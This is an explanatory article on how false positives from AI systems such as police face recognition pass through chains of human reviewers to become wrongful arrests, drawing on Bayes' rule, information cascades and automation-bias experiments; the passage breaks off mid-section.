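# How false positives from AI systems become grounds for arrests, strikes and other human action

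## What happens when people act on an AI system's output

Police forces, hospitals, banks and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick a few cases from a great many. A camera system compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. A hospital program ranks patients by how sick they are likely to become. When such a system singles out a person, place or record for attention or action, the output is a flag. Somebody then has to respond to it, for example by looking again, writing a report, signing an order or making an arrest. Some flags are wrong. A wrong flag wastes a few minutes if nobody believes it, but it does damage when people later in the process treat it as already checked by a colleague.

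A chain is the sequence of people and systems that a flag passes through before someone acts on it. A downstream actor is anyone who receives the flag, or a document based on it, from an earlier step. A detective who reads an analyst's email and a judge who reads the detective's warrant request are both downstream actors.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

Most flags come from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Its makers usually train it on examples that people have already labelled. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a spam filter. People mark emails as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which features go with the spam label, such as certain phrases or sender addresses. The program can then score a new email by how strongly it resembles known spam. Someone has to choose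 a threshold, the score above which the program raises a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more of the cases users are looking for but also produces more false positives.

In face recognition, the score measures how alike two faces are. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates how close the two sets are. London's Metropolitan Police use this live with street cameras, and their *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records the settings. On Ilford High Street on 6 January 2026, the threshold was 0.64 and the watchlist held 16,843 people. About 18,285 faces passed the cameras, the system raised 12 alerts, and officers confirmed all 12 as correct.

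A false positive is a flag on someone or something that does not have the property the system looks for. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the watchlist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 27 | 99,963 | 99,990 |
| Total | 36 | 99,964 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags, here 27 out of 99,990, or about 0.03%. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, here 27 out of 36, or 75%. The rates differ so much, despite counting the same 27 people, because of the base rate, which is how common the property is among all the cases scanned, here one person in 10,000. The false positive rate mostly matters to people walking past, who may be wrongly flagged, but an officer looking at an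 alert needs the false discovery rate to judge how likely the alert is to be wrong.

Two real deployments in Britain had nearly the same false positive rate and very different results. The Metropolitan Police reported 0.0003% over more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert, which also comes to about 0.0003%. But they got no correct alerts at all, as the campaign group behind Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) pointed out, so every flag was wrong. (There was only one, so this is an illustration and not much of a measurement.)

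The use of similar terms for different measures adds to the confusion. The Metropolitan Police calls its 0.0003% figure a "false alert rate". South West Londoner, a local news site, reported that the force's rate of false alerts had fallen from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, meaning the share of alerts that were false. The 0.56% figure is nearly two thousand times the 0.0003% figure, though both fairly describe the same cameras.

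Detectives more often use face recognition to search a database of stored photographs for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. At most one person on that list can be the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on it is innocent. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), from a wrongful-arrest suit in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, sided with the arrested man, quotes former Detroit police chief James Craig's guess that the technology used by itself would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". This off-the-cuff estimate of a false discovery rate is less damning than it sounds if someone competent reviews the list afterwards.

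### Leads, evidence and probable cause

To arrest someone, police in the United States need probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe the person committed a crime. This is a much lower standard than proof at trial. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which Luckett (2025) quotes in a law-review article on face recognition, forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows no warrants "but upon probable cause". A warrant is a judge's written order permitting an arrest or a search. To get one, an officer swears to a written statement of the facts, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether those facts are enough. The judge usually has little else to go on, so a fact the officer leaves out is unlikely to affect the decision.

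An investigative lead, such as an anonymous tip, is information that justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest. Police organisations have classified face recognition results as leads for years. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) tells the public that a match does not establish probable cause and that the detective must find corroborating evidence. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy gives officers the same rule. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, in a passage quoted by the ACLU of Minnesota, calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more" until investigators have checked it against other facts.

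Corroboration, the key term in these rules, means evidence that supports the same conclusion but does not derive from the flag. A bank record placing the suspect in the shop would count, but a second officer looking at the same two photographs would add little or no corroboration.

Police sometimes make arrests based on a facial recognition match without corroborating it. In most of the known wrongful arrests, according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland, police had received a warning that the match was a "lead only" and made the arrest anyway. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a complaint in which an arrested man's lawyers say that the officer conceded, in a January 2026 deposition, that the arrest had needed corroboration and had none. Courts have begun to enforce the distinction between a lead and grounds for arrest.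 In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had him jailed for check fraud. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case is at an early stage.

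Hospitals and militaries decide when to act by their own rules rather than by probable cause. The looser phrase "grounds for action" covers all these settings and means whatever an organisation accepts as enough reason to do something to somebody.

### From data to action

In general, an AI system turns data into a score and then a flag, an analyst uses the flag to write a request, and someone acts once an approver accepts it. Real processes skip or combine steps. In a hospital, for example, one nurse may be both analyst and approver. Each step passes on some information and usually leaves some out.

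Robert Dillon's arrest went through all seven. Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, was suspected of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The account below is his side of the story, taken from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). His lawyers plead much of it "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it.

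The data were two photographs that an officer took with his phone of a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video. The face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigating officer had the video but sent stills to neighbouring agencies, so nobody who handled the case after that had the better picture. The stored photograph used for comparison can also be old. In the Osorio case it was an old booking photo, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), though this is a newsletter and not a very strong source. Someone who receives a name without the photo's date has no reason to ask whether the man still looks like that.

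A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the stills through face recognition software and got a score of 93%. The score measured similarity, but a busy reader would very likely take it to mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The investigator received the score with no mention of the poor image quality.

The list of candidates was then narrowed to one name. The sergeant allegedly never told the investigator how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored. In a Cleveland murder case, police later testified that a search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the ACLU of Ohio, and the investigation also settled on one of them. In the Osorio case, according to Uniting Now, the software had also returned another man's Facebook profile.

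The analyst, here the sergeant, can add some of what the software leaves out. New York's police have a unit for this. In a burglary case described by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the unit stated prominently in its report to the detective that the one "possible match" was only a lead. Dillon's lawyers believe the Jacksonville email had no such caveat. The investigator wrote in his notes that the photos had "revealed a 93% match on facial features".

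More information is left out at the written request than at any other step, because the person writing it chooses what to include. The investigator had asked for license plate reader data, and neither of Dillon's vehicles had appeared in the county over the three days around the incident. He had telephoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant manager had told him the suspect was a regular customer. According to the complaint, the affidavit included none of this, nor did it include Dillon's address, which was 300 miles away.

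Sometimes an AI system's output is passed on without its provenance, the record of where a claim came from, who checked it, how and when. The Record reported that Cleveland police asked for a warrant to search a suspect's home without mentioning the software that had led them to him, and that a judge later threw out what they found there. Prosecutors appealed. In Maryland, a company's investigator gave a detective a lead on Kimberlee Williams. In a letter demanding an apology for her arrest, the ACLU (2026) argued that any real follow-up would have shown that the lead came from face recognition.

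The approver sees only the information left in the request. A judge signed Dillon's warrant the day after the investigator submitted his request. In the Osorio case, Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified the suspect. An approver who has more information can refuse. In November 2026, an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a drunk-driving suspect after reading a disclosure that the officer had used an AI tool to help write the arrest report, according to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026). That case did not involve a face match.

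Finally, eight months after the search, a sheriff's deputy from a different county arrested Dillon at his home in front of his wife. A warrant names the person to arrest and the offense. The people who had doubts were by then several offices removed from the deputy.

### How an error grows on the way

An error can pass from one person to the next without being amplified. If an analyst forwards the whole candidate list to a detective, with its scores and a warning attached, the detective is as well informed as the analyst was. Amplification takes three forms, which can occur separately.

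The harm from a false match can grow with each day a person is held, even though the error itself doesn't change. A North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail after a face match tied him to a crime in Jacksonville that he did not commit, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). Dillon's lawyers, who cite the same case, put it at nearly three months.

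The stated confidence in a match can grow even when nothing new supports it. Dillon was first an entry on a list of possible matches, and the sergeant's email then called him a 93% match. The investigator had a colleague show the restaurant manager six photographs, and the manager wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of Dillon's. The affidavit called him "the same subject identified" by face recognition, as if two separate sources had agreed. But the software had picked Dillon because he looked like the man in the video, and the police had picked the other five people because they looked like Dillon. He was therefore the most likely of the six to resemble the man the manager remembered, whether or not he was guilty.

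The error can also spread into records that a correction may never reach. Dillon's mugshot stayed online long after prosecutors dropped the charges. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported on another man caught up in a Jacksonville investigation. A judge ordered his case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed with it remained. Anyone who later finds that report has a new reason to suspect him, in an official police document.

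### Whether another step helps

Adding people to a chain can still help. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged ten people. By the force's own count in Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers let four of them walk on, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none. Unlike the software, an officer on the street can talk to the person and see their driving licence. That comes close to an independent check, a review whose chance of error does not depend on what the earlier step concluded.

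Showing identity documents can correct a false alert only if the officer is willing to believe them. South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert. He showed them several identity documents, but they demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a computer's decision when they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case themselves. He links this to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount contrary information. The officers who held Thompson seem to have had enough time and context to judge his case.

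The evidence needs to show when a further step removes errors and when it only adds approval to them. Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often each happens, because a detective who discards a bad match leaves no court file. Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition searches, and in all of them, by definition, no step stopped the error in time. Measuring how useful a step is would require counting the wrong flags that enter it, the wrong flags that get through, and the correct flags it discards.

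## Why several checks may add little

Several people usually review a flag before anyone acts on it. Each extra review often makes a mistake less likely, but how much it helps depends on what the reviewer learns that earlier people in the chain didn't already know. Probability theory has a simple rule for calculating this.

### Bayes' rule and rare targets

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 75%, for example, is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

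odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often this evidence turns up when the claim is true, divided by how often it turns up when the claim is false.

For the invented street camera in the previous section, the odds that a given passer-by is on the watchlist are 1 to 9,999 before any alert. The camera flags 90% of the people on the list and 0.027% of everyone else, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of about 3,333. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 3, which matches the 75% of wrong alerts in the earlier table. The camera is very accurate by most standards, since it sorts 99.97% of passers-by correctly, but most of its alerts are wrong because so few passers-by are on the list. At the door of a building where one visitor in 100 is on the list, the odds would start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 34 to 1 after an alert, so 97% of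 the same camera's alerts would be right.

To raise the street alerts from 25% right to 90% right, a second piece of evidence would have to move the odds from 1:3 to 9:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 27. A driving licence could probably provide that. But the second ratio has to compare true and false cases that have already produced the first piece of evidence. If a second officer looks at the same two photographs and always agrees with the software, his agreement is certain whether the match is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

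### Three reviews of the same flag

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system raises 1,000 flags, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong. Three reviewers see each flag in turn, and it stands only if all three approve it. A reviewer who actually examines the case approves 95% of the right flags and 20% of the wrong ones.

If all three examine every case independently, the 100 wrong flags fall to 20, then 4, then 0.8. The right flags also fall, from 900 to about 772, so only 0.1% of the remaining flags are wrong.

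Now suppose that only the first reviewer examines the case, and the second and third sign because a colleague already has. This leaves 855 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, so 2.3% are wrong. If the first reviewer also trusts the software and signs without checking, all 1,000 flags pass and 10% of them are wrong.

| Who examines the case | Right flags left | Wrong flags left | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
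| All three reviewers | 772 | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Only the first | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Nobody | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The file has the same three signatures in every row. A judge or commander who takes them for three independent checks will put the odds that the flag is correct at about 965 to 1. If none of the signers checked the flag, the odds remain 9 to 1.

### Partly dependent reviewers

Most real reviewers probably fall somewhere between examining everything and examining nothing. One way to describe this is with a number d, for dependence: the chance that a reviewer copies the previous decision instead of examining the case. If the previous reviewer passed the flag, then

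chance that the next reviewer passes it = d + (1 − d) × q

where q is the chance that she would pass it on her own examination (here 0.95 for a right flag and 0.20 for a wrong one). With d = 0 she is fully independent, and with d = 1 she is a rubber stamp.

Suppose she copies half the time, so d = 0.5. A wrong flag then gets past her 60% of the time instead of 20%. If the second and third reviewers both work like this, about 813 right flags and 7.2 wrong ones remain, so 0.9% of the remaining flags are wrong. That error rate is lower than with one reviewer but more than eight times the rate with three independent reviewers. Her approval multiplies the odds that a flag is right by about 1.6, compared with 4.75 for a real examination, so copying half the time makes her review well under half as useful. At d = 0.8 the multiplier is under 1.2.

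Reviewers can also be dependent without copying anyone. Suppose that 20 of the 100 wrong flags are close lookalikes photographed in bad light and the other 80 are easy to reject. Three reviewers who work separately and never speak will all pass the same 20. Each still passes 20% of wrong flags, as before, but the second and third catch nothing that the first missed, so d is 1 for wrong flags. Searching a very large face database makes such lookalikes more likely, and two language models can similarly miss the same errors. Keeping reviewers apart therefore only prevents copying. If the problem is a poor photograph, someone has to get different evidence.

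Many signatures on a decision do not help estimate d. To estimate it, an organisation would have to insert some flags it knew to be wrong, show the earlier verdict to some reviewers but not others, and compare how many of the wrong flags each group approved.

### Information cascades

It's tempting to put deference down to laziness, but a conscientious reviewer can have good reason to defer. Think of the second reviewer in the example. She receives 855 right flags and 20 wrong ones, and suppose she examines them all. She will have doubts about 5% of the right ones, which is 43 flags, and about 80% of the wrong ones, which is 16. So when she has doubts, and knows that the first reviewer did his job properly, the flag is still right 73% of the time. If she only wants to be right as often as possible, she should overrule herself and sign. (If wrongly arresting someone is much worse than missing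 a suspect, 73% may not be nearly enough, and she should stop the flag.)

An information cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to do what the people before her did, whatever her own information suggests. In the basic model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), a long line of people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, a hint that is right more often than not, and can see the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

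*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 research survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, uses named people to explain the steps of a cascade. Ann decides first and follows her signal. Bob infers her signal from her decision. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol comes third. If Ann and Bob made opposite choices, those cancel out, and Carol is in the position Ann was in. If both adopted, Carol knows that Ann had a good signal and that Bob probably did too. Together these outweigh a bad signal of her own, so she adopts regardless of her own signal. Dan, who is fourth, knows that Carol would have adopted either way, so he learns nothing from her decision. He faces the same choice she did and also adopts, as does everyone after him.

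To calculate the chance that everyone ends up wrong, suppose each private signal is right 70% of the time. Ann is wrong 30% of the time. When she is, Bob joins her if his signal is also wrong (30%) or if it is right but the coin goes against it (35%). So both choose wrongly 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, both choose rightly 59.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, and the next two people start afresh. The line therefore ends in a wrong cascade 19.5 times out of every 79, or about 25% of the time, however many people join it. One person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others helps little. If 11 people voted on their own signals without consulting each other and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

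In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), Banerjee independently reached similar conclusions and gave a starker example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person then gets a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, so she goes by the 51% and picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after. All 100 eat at A, even though their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had been someone who always followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

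The people in these stories go wrong without being careless or biased, because they can see each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. In the version of the model where people can also see all the earlier signals, the shared evidence keeps growing and they eventually settle on the right answer. This is an argument for having each reviewer in a chain pass on what they looked at along with their verdict.

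The model also implies that an AI system can make a group of reviewers less accurate by going first, as it usually does. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else should follow, even if that person's advantage is tiny. Suppose the software is right 71% of the time and each human reviewer 70%. All the humans should then copy the software, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 25% without the software. Some courts guard against this by having senior judges vote last. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and US Navy courts do something similar, according to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues.

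Cascades break easily. However many people join one, it rests on the information of the first few, so a single new public fact can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public evidence when each person's private signal is right 75% of the time. The thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time if nothing new comes out, and 98% of the time if ten pieces of public evidence come out along the way, each no better than one private signal. This only helps if the evidence reaches the people deciding. In the Dillon case, according to his lawyers, the licence plate data never reached the judge.

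It is harder to tell how often cascades happen outside economists' models, because people who all do the same thing may all have good evidence. In one example from the 2021 survey, Zhang (2010) found that patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused those kidneys. An earlier patient may have refused for reasons unrelated to the kidney, but the next patient sees only the refusal.

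### How institutions differ from the model

People in a police investigation differ in how much they know, whereas the basic model gives everyone an equally good private signal. A judge can decide whether the facts in an affidavit would justify an arrest, but she usually can't tell whether they are true. She has no private signal on that question, so she is in a worse position than the people in Ann and Bob's line. An officer who meets the suspect may have better evidence than everyone before him combined. The model allows for late arrivals who know more, and they are the people most likely to break a cascade.

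The other big difference is that reviewers only see cases that somebody has flagged. In the model, a line of people can settle on adopting or rejecting, and people keep arriving either way. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note an exception in academic publishing. A paper that one journal rejects goes on to another, whose referee may hear about the rejection, but an acceptance ends the process, so only rejections can accumulate. With flags, approvals accumulate instead, because one reviewer's rejection usually ends the matter. A reviewer late in the chain therefore sees only approvals, and may find an unbroken run of them impressive even though she could not have seen anything else.

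Nobody reviews the cases that the system did not flag, either. In the street camera example, one person on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert, and adding reviewers will not find him. Reviewers can only remove flags, and some of the flags they remove will be correct. The three careful reviewers above threw out 128 of the 900 correct flags, which in a hospital could mean 128 sick patients who don't get a visit. An organisation that tracks only the cases it acted on won't notice either kind of miss.

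### Counting one report twice

The verdicts discussed so far have travelled in one direction, but in a network, a report can also return to its sender and look like new information.

Engineers who connect sensors to each other have worried for decades about counting the same evidence twice. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann's patent *Method and apparatus for fusing signals with partially known independent error components* describes a military example. One station in a network studies reconnaissance photographs, and another estimates where enemy troops are. The photo station reports some features that might matter. The troop station identifies one as a possible tank battalion getting ready to move. It could be many other things, but a battalion would be important, so the station sends out a low-confidence warning. The photo station receives the warning, checks its pictures of the place and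 finds a feature that fits. Nobody there knows that the warning came from that same picture, so the station reports a battalion with high confidence. The troop station treats this as confirmation and calls for an aggressive response.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the initial odds of a battalion were 1 to 20 and that the photograph has a likelihood ratio of 4. Counting the photograph once makes a battalion about 17% likely. If the photo station treats the warning as new evidence and multiplies by 4 again, the probability rises to 44%. If the troop station then does the same with the "confirmation", it rises to 76%, although the only evidence is still the one photograph.

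Sensor networks mostly handle measurements, such as the position of a car, so engineers work with variance, a measure of how far off an estimate is likely to be. An estimate's precision is 1 divided by its variance. When two estimates have independent errors, their precisions add, so two estimates with a variance of 1 each combine into one with a variance of ½. But if both came from the same instrument, the second adds nothing and the variance should stay at 1.

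Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, show what goes wrong when the overlap is partial. Let the first estimate have precision a + g and the second b + g, where g is the part that comes from a shared source. Adding them up gives a + b + 2g, which counts the shared part twice. Covariance intersection, a method that Julier and Uhlmann developed, avoids this by taking a weighted average of the precisions:

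combined precision = w × (a + g) + (1 − w) × (b + g) = w × a + (1 − w) × b + g

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Because the two weights add up to 1, the shared part g counts exactly once, even if its size is unknown. The program picks the w that gives the most precise result. For a single number, this means keeping the more precise estimate and ignoring the other. The method is more useful when the estimates are precise in different directions, for example when one sensor is precise from east to west and the other from north to south.

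Forsling and colleagues also simulated the problem on a road. A car and a truck both track a white van approaching a junction and keep exchanging estimates of its position. When the car treats the truck's estimates as independent, it counts the same information repeatedly and becomes far too confident. It then gives new measurements too little weight, so when the van turns left, the car's estimate of its path overshoots the turn. This doesn't happen with covariance intersection. These results come from a single simulated run, though Forsling and colleagues describe it as typical. They are worrying for arrests because the overconfidence also made later evidence less effective.

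Covariance intersection is too cautious when two equally good sources really are independent, because it gains nothing from having both. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the case of two estimates with a variance of 1, where the combined estimate still has a variance of 1, and argues that it is worth measuring how far sources overlap instead of always assuming the worst. Julier and Uhlmann suggest a compromise in which each station gives full credit to its own measurements and treats whatever arrives from the others as possibly second-hand. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives another remedy, in which each station passes on only what was new in its latest measurement, not its whole updated conclusion.

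Police can't apply covariance intersection to a case file, because the statements in it don't come with variances. The method also assumes that no estimate's precision is overstated, which is doubtful for a "93% match". But the compromise carries over quite well to police work. An officer can give full weight to what he saw himself and count two reports as one until he knows where each came from. He can also write "I checked his licence and he lives 300 miles away" instead of "I agree that it's him".

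### When a longer chain does help

Organisations still have reason to keep several reviewers, because three mediocre ones who judge independently can do better than one good reviewer whose colleagues trust him. In the example of 1,000 flags, three mediocre reviewers could replace the three good ones. Each would still pass 95% of right flags but would also pass half of the wrong ones. If they were independent, 772 right flags and 12.5 wrong ones would get through, so 1.6% would be wrong, compared with 2.3% for one good reviewer and two colleagues who trust him.

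Not everyone has to decide independently, either. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their place in the line might agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Those few couldn't learn from others, but everybody after them would have several independent opinions to go on. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a more surprising result from Acemoglu and others (2011). In it, the tenth person in line has a one-in-ten chance of seeing no earlier decisions, the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance, and so on. The people who see none, called "sacrificial lambs", are wrong as often as anyone acting alone, and they become rarer further down the line. But each of them adds new information, and in the long run that is enough for everyone else to choose correctly.

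A chain of four officials is far too short to reach the long-run result, but one independent reviewer can still help a lot. In the 1,000-flag example, if the first reviewer examines each case and the other two defer to him, 20 wrong flags get through. If the second reviewer can't see his verdict and has to examine each case herself, that number drops to 4, provided that she doesn't just make the same mistakes. She also rejects another 43 correct flags.

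## How reviewers respond to a machine's answer

The previous section used invented figures for how often a reviewer copies the verdict before hers. Psychology experiments give some idea of the real figures. They usually show people a computer's answer, which is sometimes wrong, and record what they do with it. The results vary a lot. Fingerprint examiners tended to pick wrong prints from the top of a computer's list, while college admissions officers barely reacted to a computer's score.

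Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, leads to two kinds of mistakes. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag, and only this kind can turn a false positive into an arrest.

### Competing tasks

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, gives the standard account. Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means not watching an automated system closely enough. The review traced both largely to attention. When people have several tasks at once, the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, and they neglect the automated one because it seems to be running fine. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and to teams as well as individuals.

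Reviewers can have good reason to check a reliable system less often. A nurse with twelve patients should probably spend more of her day on the ones that no machine is monitoring. But a more reliable system gives her less practice at catching its mistakes.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and US air defences, and argue that training, design and better procedures can reduce it. Both conclusions could be right, since reducing a bias is easier than preventing it. Instructions alone do look weak, though. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people compared pairs of faces while seeing a made-up algorithm's verdicts. They leaned towards those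 verdicts even when the researchers had told them to ignore the algorithm. A "lead only" warning on a police match report is a similar instruction.

### The flag as a starting hypothesis

A detective who is given a name with a photograph only has to decide whether it's the same man, instead of working out who he is, and will naturally start by looking for features that fit.

Fingerprint examiners review candidates selected by a machine every day. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) searches a database for prints resembling one from a crime scene and returns a ranked list. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted thousands of prepared lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists included the true match, and the researchers varied its rank from first to last.

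When the examiners chose a wrong print, it was more likely to be one from the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. A print's position on the list affected them, but the computer's match scores did not, so a laboratory that hid the scores and kept the ranking would probably have left the more harmful influence in place. Starting at the top is usually a good habit, because when AFIS finds the right person it mostly ranks him first, but it is harmful when the culprit isn't in the database, because someone else will be at the top of the list.

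A suggested match can also change how good the original evidence looks. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, asked examiners whether marks from crime scenes were clear enough to compare. Examiners were more inclined to accept a mark when they saw it beside another person's print than when they saw it alone, even if the mark was highly unsuitable. An examiner can therefore make a mistake before the comparison starts, by accepting a mark she would have rejected without a suggested match.

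### Reading ambiguous evidence

People are bad at telling whether two photographs show the same stranger, so a computer's verdict could strongly influence them. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, excluding 33 from the analysis because they had failed an easy test with celebrity faces. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the pair showed different people to "absolutely certain" that it showed the same person.

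One group saw only the pairs of faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a computer or a human had already made this decision. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the "same" label and half saw the "different" label, regardless of whether the faces matched.

| Label | Wrongly matched two different people | Correctly matched the same person |
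| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Howard and colleagues then asked whether the label had made people worse at comparing faces or just readier to give one of the two answers. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, measures these separately. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, and the criterion is how alike two faces must look for that person to call them a match. The label clearly moved the criterion. Sensitivity was 1.39 without a label, 1.38 with "different" and 1.24 with "same", differences small enough to be chance. The volunteers apparently looked as carefully as before but required less likeness when told to expect a match. On borderline pairs, the labels moved answers by about one step on the scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat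 certain this is the same person".

A volunteer who saw the "same" label acted as if she copied it about 7% of the time and otherwise made up her own mind. (This puts *d*, from the previous section, at 0.07, and the figures for matching and non-matching pairs both give roughly this value.) Her verdict that two faces matched would multiply the odds of a true match by about 2.9, compared with 3.7 if she had seen no label. The label made her verdict weaker evidence, but she was far from approving it automatically. However, the volunteers had no time limit, and the labels were right only half the time. Real software is much more accurate, so the people who work with it have a better reason to rely on it.

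Labels from a human had about the same effect as labels from a computer. The gap in false matches between pairs labelled "same" and "different" was 8.7 percentage points for the computer and 8.3 for the human, even though 18% of volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8% distrusted a computer's. So a supervisor who checks a detective's conclusion, but never sees the software, is probably open to much the same influence as the detective was.

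Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the exercise with faces partly hidden by masks and found that the algorithm's decisions swayed people more. People therefore defer most to the software on hard pictures, which it is also most likely to get wrong.

### Responsibility and effort

People who share a task often do less than they would alone, because each assumes that somebody else will deal with it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When a match passes from an analyst to a detective, each may believe that checking it is mainly the other's job. The analyst may forward a doubtful match because it's only a lead and the detective is supposed to check it. The detective may accept it because it came from the unit that specialises in matches.

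The evidence for this among reviewers of AI outputs is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability, and lists making people more accountable for decisions among the proposed remedies. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. That fits the theory, but neither source shows that a reviewer checks less carefully because a colleague has already signed.

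The evidence that effort discourages corrections is more direct. Agreeing with a flag usually takes a click or a signature, while disagreeing may take a written explanation, a phone call and an argument with the person who raised it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. An organisation can therefore unintentionally make its reviewers less likely to correct errors by asking them to justify rejections but not approvals.

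### How often experts give way

The most useful figures on professionals come from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI program. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the correct side of that threshold.

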